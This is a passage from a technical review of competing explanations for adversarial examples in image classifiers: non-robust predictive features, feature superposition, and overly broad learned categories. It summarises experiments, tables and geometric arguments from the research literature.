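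In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had proposed this same copying of features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may call a horse in a field a frog. A new network trained on this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Copying helps the new network only if the copied features predict the correct label.

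The reply is convincing about usefulness, but people can see some useful features, such as a green background. Wallace's result therefore means that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of invisible features. The argument for invisible features relies on the small size of the alterations and on the test with shifted labels. Adversarial examples also don't always contain useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some from which a new network couldn't learn to classify ordinary pictures.

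Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples come from such flaws, but claimed that fixing the flaws would leave the other kind in place. Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind is. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. If an alteration also changed the output of these four, they attributed its effect to a feature of the data, and otherwise to a flaw in the attacked network.

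With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the other four networks. At the usual budget of 8/255, only 0.2% had little effect on them, so by this measure almost all successful attacks exploit shared features. But the five networks have the same design and training procedure, so they could also share flaws, which this measure would count as features of the data.

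### Why attacks transfer

If two networks learn from similar pictures, they will probably find many of the same predictive patterns, including the fragile ones. An alteration that reverses such a pattern will fool both networks. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues could use the same altered images to fool networks trained on separate data.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation by training five network designs on the shifted-label pictures, which they had made by attacking a single network. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often, after ordinary training, by attacks built on the original network. The explanation predicts this pattern because both results depend on how easily a design learns the original network's fragile features, but five designs are a small sample.

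### Texture and shape

Experiments without adversarial attacks also gave evidence that networks use different cues from people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories. Four image classifiers labelled the same pictures.

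When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015, which labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant. It was 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the four networks.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks used texture because it was enough for their task. ImageNet, the usual training set for large classifiers, has a thousand categories. A network that could analyse only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without combining them into a shape, still had the right category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. The team then repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. On the repainted pictures, the patch network's success rate was only 10%. A ResNet-50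 trained on them chose shape over texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures. It also coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as noise and changes in contrast, though not with blur.

The network had the same design in both cases, so the change in cues came from the data. That supports the premise that networks learn whatever cues work on their training data. The result is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, because people can see elephant skin too but give it less weight. A texture can also be robust, as Ilyas and colleagues defined the term, if a small perturbation can't turn it into another texture. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores don't describe current models.

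### Are non-robust features real features?

A pattern can predict a label and still have nothing to do with the thing the label names. If someone stamps a small mark on every training picture of a cat, a network will learn to predict "cat" from the mark, and the mark will be useful by the definition above. Li and colleagues used a similar comparison to argue that usefulness for one task is too weak a test, and that a real feature of cats should also help a network that learns in some other way.

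Li and colleagues used networks trained with labels to build two sets of pictures, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels but trained networks to match two altered versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. A simple classifier then used each network's representations to sort pictures into categories. Li and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary training pictures, and took the worst result of the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this was 79.1% for the robust features and 30.7% for the non-robust ones.

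Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

This result contradicts Ilyas and colleagues less than the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it predicts the labels of new pictures, and non-robust features still did that well in Li and colleagues' tests with labels. A pattern that separates cats from dogs doesn't have to help a network fill in a missing patch. But if the structure of the world leads nearly every learner to certain concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, then patterns that are useful only to one training method are unlikely to be among them.

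Using another training method doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues trained a network on the robust dataset by matching altered versions of pictures, its accuracy under attack was 0.23%.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that non-robust features are useful for prediction and are not by-products of overfitting. People may fail to recognise them only because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread finely over the whole image. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence that the features are not by-products of overfitting. They tested the networks from the relabelling experiment on a separate set of photographs that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10, and the networks still got 55% right after training with random labels and 44% after training with shifted ones.

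Results on medical images are less favourable. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels on five datasets. The new network correctly classified 59.24% of tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% of chest X-rays, compared with 50%. But when the team changed the contrast of the test images, blurred them, compressed them or added noise, the accuracy of networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to slightly above chance, though not on the chest X-rays.

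The same study compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On ordinary tissue images, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. On distorted tissue images, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. On distorted retinal scans, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. So a pattern can predict disease in one collection of images and fail after a change that wouldn't trouble a doctor. Patterns are always predictive for a particular source of images, and those that predict only there are more like the stamped mark than a cat's ears.

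### What the view predicts

If non-robust features really predict the label, a larger network will likely keep using them and may even learn more of them. More training pictures from the same source won't make the network much harder to fool either, since the same features predict the labels of those pictures too. On this view, networks can become far more accurate while staying easy to fool, unless something in their training discourages the use of these features. Adversarial training does this, and the view explains why it lowers accuracy somewhat, since the network stops using information that helped it predict labels.

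If adversarial examples came from immature concepts, one would expect the opposite, because making a network stronger should be enough to fix them. The view still allows for some powerful networks to be robust. Engstrom and colleagues noted that the existence of non-robust features in the data doesn't guarantee that every model will learn them, and that some designs might be unable to. Broader data could also make networks more robust. If training pictures came from many cameras and had many levels of compression, a pattern that worked for only one camera or level would be less useful. A network that became robust through such data would therefore fit the view, but it would count against the view if a network became robust just by growing, with the same data and training method.

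The direct evidence comes from fairly small experiments. Both 2026 repetitions of the relabelling experiment used convolutional networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the largest test in the original paper had nine categories. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for transformers and higher-resolution images, but they haven't tested either.

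## The view that the concept is present but badly encoded

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to predictive patterns in the data, but an attack can also succeed without using these patterns. Nakkiran showed this in his 2019 reply by building adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others.

Nakkiran trained a target network, plus ten more with the same design and different random starting weights. His attack had to fool the target while keeping the other ten networks on the right answer, so it had to avoid patterns they had all learned. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it still fooled the target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary attack. But a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer on only 0.8% of its images, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

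Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on pictures from ordinary attacks classified 23.7% of real test photographs correctly. A network trained on his pictures classified only 2.5% correctly, and 75.9% of its answers matched the shifted labels. It had therefore learned what a person would see in the pictures and almost nothing else.

He also designed a task whose data has no fragile patterns. Every picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every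 test picture. It had learned the right distinction and then become fragile while memorising the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that a new network can't learn from the pictures that don't transfer, which supports their link between transfer and predictive patterns. Ordinary attacks do transfer, and at the usual budget Crawford and colleagues traced almost none of them to flaws in a single network. So errors like Nakkiran's are easy to find on purpose, but ordinary attacks mostly find other kinds. Still, the black and white squares show that a network can be fragile even when nothing in the data accounts for it. A network might likewise have a good concept of a cat but misapply it because of how the concept is stored. Superposition is the most developed proposal for how this happens.

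### Storing more features than dimensions

Each layer of a network encodes its input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. A feature is usually thought of as a direction in the space these numbers define, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the layer's activity extends in that direction. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a change along one does not affect the others.

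Many networks have to distinguish more categories than they have dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, separates a thousand categories using 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 words and word pieces using 4,096 dimensions.

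Superposition means letting the directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with two features that share one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. Suppose each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs. The shared code fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in one of every 10,000 inputs. A network that gave the dimension to one feature and ignored the other would be wrong about the ignored one in 1% of inputs. That is 50 times as many errors, even if each failure of the shared code counts as two errors, one for each feature.

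Overlapping features interfere with each other. When a later layer reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the total interference stays small and the network can learn thresholds that suppress it. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, chosen so that their interference pushes the reading in the same direction. These small effects add up, as the small pixel changes did in the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs.

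If this view is right, a network can easily have clear concepts and still be fragile. Its direction for "cat" could respond to the same animals a person would call cats in every photograph anyone is likely to take, and still pick up interference from hundreds of unrelated features when an attacker deliberately causes it.

### A worked example

Suppose a network stores three features, with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, in two dimensions. Their directions are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1/2. To read feature 1, the network measures how far the activity extends along its arrow:

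reading = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

If only feature 2 is active, this reading is negative, and a network that treats negative readings as zero makes no mistake. Shi and colleagues show that such a network reads any single active feature perfectly. But if all three features are equally strong, the arrows cancel, and the activity is the same as for an input with no features.

An attacker who wants to hide feature 1 can change the three strengths by a total of ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each feature had its own dimension, the best attack would put the whole change into x₁ and lower the reading by ε. With overlapping arrows, the best attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂ and x₃ by half as much each. The reading then falls by

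√(1² + (1/2)² + (1/2)²) · ε = √1.5 · ε ≈ 1.22 ε

The attacker can lower the network's reading of feature 1 by about 0.71 ε without changing x₁, by raising x₂ and x₃. This would have no effect if each feature had its own dimension. Feature 1 is still as strong as before, and only the network's reading of it is wrong.

For n arrows of length 1 spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor of √1.5 becomes √(n/m). An attack of fixed length therefore moves a reading twice as far with four features per dimension as it would if each feature had its own dimension, and ten times as far with a hundred features per dimension. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap between arrows, which implies that the average squared factor can't be less than n/m, the value reached when the arrows are evenly spread.

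This illustration leaves out a lot. Real networks have thresholds, and a real attacker changes pixels and can't set each feature directly. The factor is modest for a single layer, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the damage compounds, because false activity in one layer becomes the input to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

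### Toy networks

Researchers first tested the idea on tiny networks whose features they could choose. Such a network compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list. It packs in more features when each one is active less often. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2022 report that introduced these networks found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed. The attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length.

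Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment as part of four lines of evidence. In the theoretical one, they argue that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including their noise-like appearance and the loss of accuracy that comes with adversarial training. If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network has room for fewer features, which could make it less accurate.

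In another experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability clearly dipped once, where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number. One weakness of the experiment is that it changes the data along with the superposition. Gorton and Lewis reply that rarer features should make attacks harder, because less of the network responds to any given input, so the real effect of superposition may be larger than they measured.

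Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in the other direction. Adversarial training on the same data reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the one pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But the robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict. Either some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others, as Gorton and Lewis suspect, or adversarial training also helps in some other way.

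In these experiments, a successful attack makes the reconstruction worse, which isn't quite the same as causing a wrong label. Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier instead. Its input consists of separate pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack, without a person judging whether the input had really changed class.

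For a network with no thresholds, they derived the best attack:

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Here δ is the change to the inputs, E is the matrix that turns inputs into internal activity, and w_a and w_b are the directions of the correct class and the wrong one. The attack changes each input in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the difference between w_a and w_b. If directions overlap, this includes inputs that are evidence for classes other than these two. Attacks found by the standard search matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

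Shi and colleagues caution that the formula by itself doesn't establish superposition as the cause of the vulnerability. A network with no overlap also has a best attack. The stronger evidence comes from varying the number of classes that share each dimension. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget changed as follows:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
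|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the team found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The network's answer changed only when a different class really had the most evidence. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

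These are direct interventions, so they are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. But crowding isn't the only thing that matters. In the table, the two networks with three classes per dimension have the same factor from the worked example, yet the one with five dimensions kept almost twice the robust accuracy of the other.

### Image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis did this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that each learn a long list of candidate directions and approximate a layer's activity by adding up only a few of them. Layers with more superposition should be harder to approximate this way.

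Finally, Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the view of Ilyas and colleagues offers one. If a network drops its fragile patterns during adversarial training, it has fewer features to store. Superposition would then fall because the network had become robust, and it need not have caused the original fragility.

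They also counted active directions in an ordinary ResNet-18. In the last group of layers, a clean picture activated about 126 on average, and one altered by a strong, many-step attack activated about 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the count could also rise because an attacked picture is unlike anything the autoencoder learned from, and a one-step attack left the count almost unchanged at 128.

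Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, image classifiers built on the transformer design, to control how much the directions for the categories overlapped. When they compressed the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects well. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and only 0.16 with ten.

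Robust accuracy hardly moved, though. Here are the results for attacks of up to 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten categories | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on foggy, blurred or noisy photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of too little capacity, since accuracy on distorted photographs rises with capacity and accuracy under attack doesn't. But the numbers are also hard to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between categories from 0.61 to 0.12, which should have made the network much more robust if that overlap were the main weakness. Of the photographs that the network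 classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with two dimensions and about 15% with ten. So overlap at the output layer explains the form an attack takes much better than it explains why attacks succeed. A defender of superposition can answer that the earlier layers are still full of overlapping features. That may be true, but the experiment didn't control those layers.

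Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and agree that it isn't necessary. An older result supports this, since the linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s was just as easy to fool and had no internal layer in which to store overlapping features. An attacker exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and they suggest that this may be superposition in cramped networks and something else in others.

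### Robust networks with more features

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on networks of many sizes. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many features a layer effectively uses:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the layer's total activity. If four features share the activity equally, F is 4, and if one dominates, F falls towards 1. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

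Adversarial training as much as doubled F in networks that only had to separate two categories, but lowered it by up to 60% in networks that had to separate ten. Small networks lost features and large ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 of normal width trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. The gain in the deep layers disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. The team suggests that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to give up some features.

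This could reconcile their findings with those of Gorton and Lewis, who used the same design on a much harder task. A ResNet-18 may have no spare capacity when it has to distinguish a thousand ImageNet categories. Even so, the results contradict the claim that a robust network must store fewer features. They don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability, because F counts features and doesn't measure how harmfully their directions overlap. A network could add features and still arrange them so that they overlap less harmfully. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend it only for comparing networks measured in the same way.

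### More room, or more features to fill it

This view's predictions for stronger models depend on how a network uses extra dimensions. If a larger model stores the same features with more room for each, it should become more robust without adversarial training. The improvement would be slow, because by the formula in the worked example, halving an attacker's advantage takes four times as many dimensions.

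This view is most plausible where the list of things to store is fixed, like a classifier's categories or a language model's vocabulary. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of open language models in which error was almost inversely proportional to width, as we would expect if overlap within a fixed vocabulary caused much of the error. But the comparison tested for overlap only at the output stage, and the vision transformers above became no more robust when their categories had more room at that stage.

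If a larger model fills the space with new features, the number of features per dimension stays the same or rises, and the model remains about as easy to fool while representing more concepts. Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in large language models for this reason. Text from the internet contains a long tail of rare but useful concepts, and researchers already need larger sparse autoencoders for larger models. The new features might be the crisper concepts that Olah expected from stronger networks, in which case his prediction would hold without any gain in robustness.

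Because the view is consistent with either outcome, the trend in robust accuracy can't test it without a separate measure of superposition in the models. A better test would be to vary the amount of superposition throughout a full-sized network, keeping the data and training goal the same, and then attack the network. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. Bereska and colleagues propose trying network designs that discourage superposition. If such a network resisted strong attacks much better than an ordinary one of equal accuracy, bad encoding would be a major cause of adversarial examples in practice. If it failed just as often, superposition would matter mainly to researchers trying to read the network's features.

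## The view that learned categories extend far beyond human ones

Superposition concerns how a network stores a concept, while this view concerns which inputs the network assigns to it. A network may classify every ordinary photograph of a cat as "cat", along with a vast number of other images, most of which a person would not recognize as anything. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes such a category as "a squiggly alien set in imagespace".

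In their 2026 paper, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure how far these categories extend. They propose that adversarial examples exist because these categories extend so far. If the images a network calls cats spread in nearly every direction through the space of possible images, then any photograph of a dog is close to an image the network calls a cat.

### Sampling a category from noise

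A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so each possible picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that concept, which for CIFAR-10 means with a probability of at least 0.9.

Nobody can list every image to which a network assigns a "cat" probability of at least 0.9, so researchers draw samples from this set. They start with random noise and change the pixels by following the gradient, as an attacker would, until the probability reaches 0.9, keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. Each sample starts from new noise, and the largest collections contain a million samples. For an ordinary network, the samples still look like noise to a person.

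To estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, the team used the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of dimensions of the whole space, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D directions at right angles to one another, chosen to follow the shape of the cloud of samples. In three dimensions, a round cloud and a needle-shaped one give:

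Variances 1, 1 and 1: PR = 3² / 3 = 3

Variances 1, 0.01 and 0.01: PR = 1.02² / 1.0002 ≈ 1.04

The "cat" samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. On ImageNet, where each picture has 150,528 colour values, the ratio was over 130,000 for samples from a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

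The team found similar numbers for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description, so any phrase can serve as a category. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and spread over about as many dimensions as those for the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg".

Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If a category allowed two distinguishable settings in each direction, it would contain about a million images with 20 dimensions. With 3,060 dimensions, the number of images would have 922 digits.

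### Why such a category would be close to every image

To connect dimension with distance, the team modelled a category as a filled ellipsoid that has width in only d of the D dimensions and sits at a random place in image space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its half-widths.

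The first term covers the directions in which the category has no width. In these directions the image has to change by the full difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the square of that difference averages 1/6. For d = 20, the term is 3,052/6, or about 509. For d = 3,060, it is 12/6, or 2. An attacker who may change every colour value by 8/255 can cover a squared distance of about 3, which is more than 2 and far less than 509.

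The second term measures how far the image lies beyond the category's edge in the directions where the category has width. It adds at most 3.3 for d = 20, but it can determine the result for d = 3,060. There, it is zero if R is at least 22.6, 44 if the category is as spread out as random noise (an R of about 16), and about 466 if R is 1. In that last case, the category with 3,060 dimensions is almost as far away as the one with 20. A high-dimensional category is therefore close to every image only if it is wide in most of its dimensions.

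### The test on 18 networks

This explanation implies that networks with higher robust accuracy should have categories with fewer dimensions, and that random images should lie further from those categories. Salvatore and colleagues checked both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Both held, although nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional categories. These are four of the 18:

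| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | A recognisable dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | A recognisable horse, dog and deer |

The last two rows cover only the categories whose samples a person could recognise. Averaged over all ten categories, the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. An estimate based on distances between neighbouring samples was at least 150 for these networks and about 24 for photographs. The directions in which the networks' samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend, and samples from the most robust ones began to contain textures and parts of objects.

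The two accounts are compatible, although Salvatore and colleagues see a problem for that of Ilyas and colleagues. The robust networks' whole categories had shrunk, which seems to be more than ignoring some fragile patterns. But if thousands of faint patterns each raise the score for "cat", a search can turn almost any noise into a "cat" by adding them up. A network that stops using those patterns can no longer be fooled by any combination of them, so its category shrinks.

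The two predictions are also less independent than they look. The search starts at noise, and an ordinary network reaches 0.9 after a small change, so the samples are still mostly noise and vary about equally in all 3,072 directions, as random noise does. For the most robust networks, the search covered a squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images, so little of the starting noise can have survived. A low participation ratio may therefore mostly reflect that the search had to move far, and robust networks are designed to require larger changes.

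### Noisy cats and other starting points

The figures 3,060 and 10 measure different things. The network's 3,060 covers every image it classifies as a cat, including images that a search constructed to be classified that way, while the 10 for people covers only photographs of cats. People also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and photographs with strange colours, and on televisions with bad reception.

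The formula for the participation ratio gives an idea of how much this matters. If photographs have a ratio of 10, adding random noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise it to about 40, and people could still recognise many of them. Four times as much noise variance would raise it to about 230, close to the average for the most robust networks, though people could recognise fewer of the pictures. A cat surrounded by pure noise is also still a cat, and that noise can vary in many hundreds of directions. Nobody has measured the full human category, which would require altering images until a person became confident of seeing a cat.

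In the strict, topological sense, a network's category and a person's both have full dimension, so counting dimensions can't distinguish them. A network's confidence changes continuously with the colour values, so if an image scores 0.95, all images close enough to it score above 0.9. The category therefore contains a small region that extends in all 3,072 directions. The same applies to a person whose confidence changes gradually, so any difference between the two categories has to lie in how widely they spread.

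The estimate of that spread depends on where the search begins. Images of a single flat colour differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue. If the search started from such images and moved them as little as it moves noise, the samples would have a participation ratio of about 3, even with the same network and category. The figure of 3,060 is good evidence that the category comes close to almost any noise image, but it doesn't measure the category's overall shape.

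It also doesn't measure volume. No image can have a probability of 0.9 for two categories, so the ten CIFAR-10 categories don't overlap, and on average each can take up at most a tenth of image space. For ImageNet's thousand categories, the limit is a thousandth. Each category can still come near every image, as thin threads through a room can come near every point in it while filling almost none of the space.

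Other methods support the claim about closeness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training photographs of other categories and changed them only within a random slice of image space. A slice with few dimensions will usually hit a category only if the category has many dimensions, just as a random line through a room usually hits a large sheet of paper but misses a wire. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find images that the network assigned to the target category with 50% probability. By this measure, each category had more than 3,000 dimensions. The result doesn't rely on starting from noise.

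In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs for the smallest change that produced a wrong label, then repeatedly for the smallest one at right angles to all the earlier ones. The distance to a wrong label grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. The changes became noticeable only after more than 50 directions for an ordinary network, and at about the 20th for an adversarially trained one. So wrong categories lie close to real photographs in many directions, though 50 is a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

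### Errors close to every point on a sphere

An earlier experiment shows that a set of errors can be tiny and still be close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, replaced photographs with points on two nested spheres in 500 dimensions. A network had to tell whether a point was on the inner sphere, with a radius of 1, or the outer sphere, with a radius of 1.3.

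After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

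They proved that on these spheres any classifier with even a small error rate must have errors nearby. The errors are furthest from the other points when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to the equator. The height of a random point above or below the equator is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that contains 1% of the surface must therefore reach down to a height of about 0.10, which puts it close to most points. In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

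Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. With one error in ten million, it is still only 0.23. Several quite different networks came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

On this account, a few errors in a space with many dimensions are enough to make a network fragile, even if it has no faulty concept. But a classifier can separate the spheres without any errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary between the spheres is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. When the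 team started this network from a perfect boundary and kept training it, the average loss fell and adversarial examples reappeared. The loss fell because the network became more confident on typical points, which outweighed the rare errors.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A classifier can therefore tell the spheres apart by checking whether a new point has many training points within a distance slightly above 1.41, and a small change to the point doesn't affect the result. Ordinary training of ordinary networks didn't find this robust solution.

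### From spheres to photographs

Geometry leaves classifiers more room to improve on real images than on the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry would therefore have allowed that network's errors to be about five times as far away, which would have made it harder to fool.

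Later theorems gave similar results for any classifier, including a perfect one, if each category of images spreads fairly evenly through image space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this condition on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around the images of each category and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. With volumes that small, the best-known theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

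Attacks nevertheless got easier with resolution. For a seed classifier built on CLIP, the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of pictures was ten times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks. The earlier example of a linear classifier showed that a network can produce this trend by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the result about spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

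Salvatore and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by attributing the problem to the category the network has learned. Training can change which images a network accepts as cats, whereas a designer can't change the number of colour values without changing the pictures.

### Wider networks and robust networks

Fort and colleagues found in 2022 that the extent of a category, which may cause fragility, generally grows as networks get stronger. Categories had more dimensions in wider networks, in networks trained on more pictures, and in networks that coped better with noise and other ordinary distortions. Of the improvements they tested, only averaging the answers of several networks lowered the dimension.

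Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both studies, whose results seem to conflict. Better networks had larger categories in 2022, but more robust ones had smaller categories in 2026. The results can be consistent, because the earlier study compared networks by accuracy and resistance to ordinary distortions, whereas the later one compared them by resistance to attacks. The methods also differ, since a search within a slice doesn't measure the same thing as the spread of samples that began as noise. The problem is the extra images that a person would reject, not high dimension in itself. A category that covers foggy, blurred and noisy cats has to be larger than one that covers only clear photographs, and a person's category is large in this way too.

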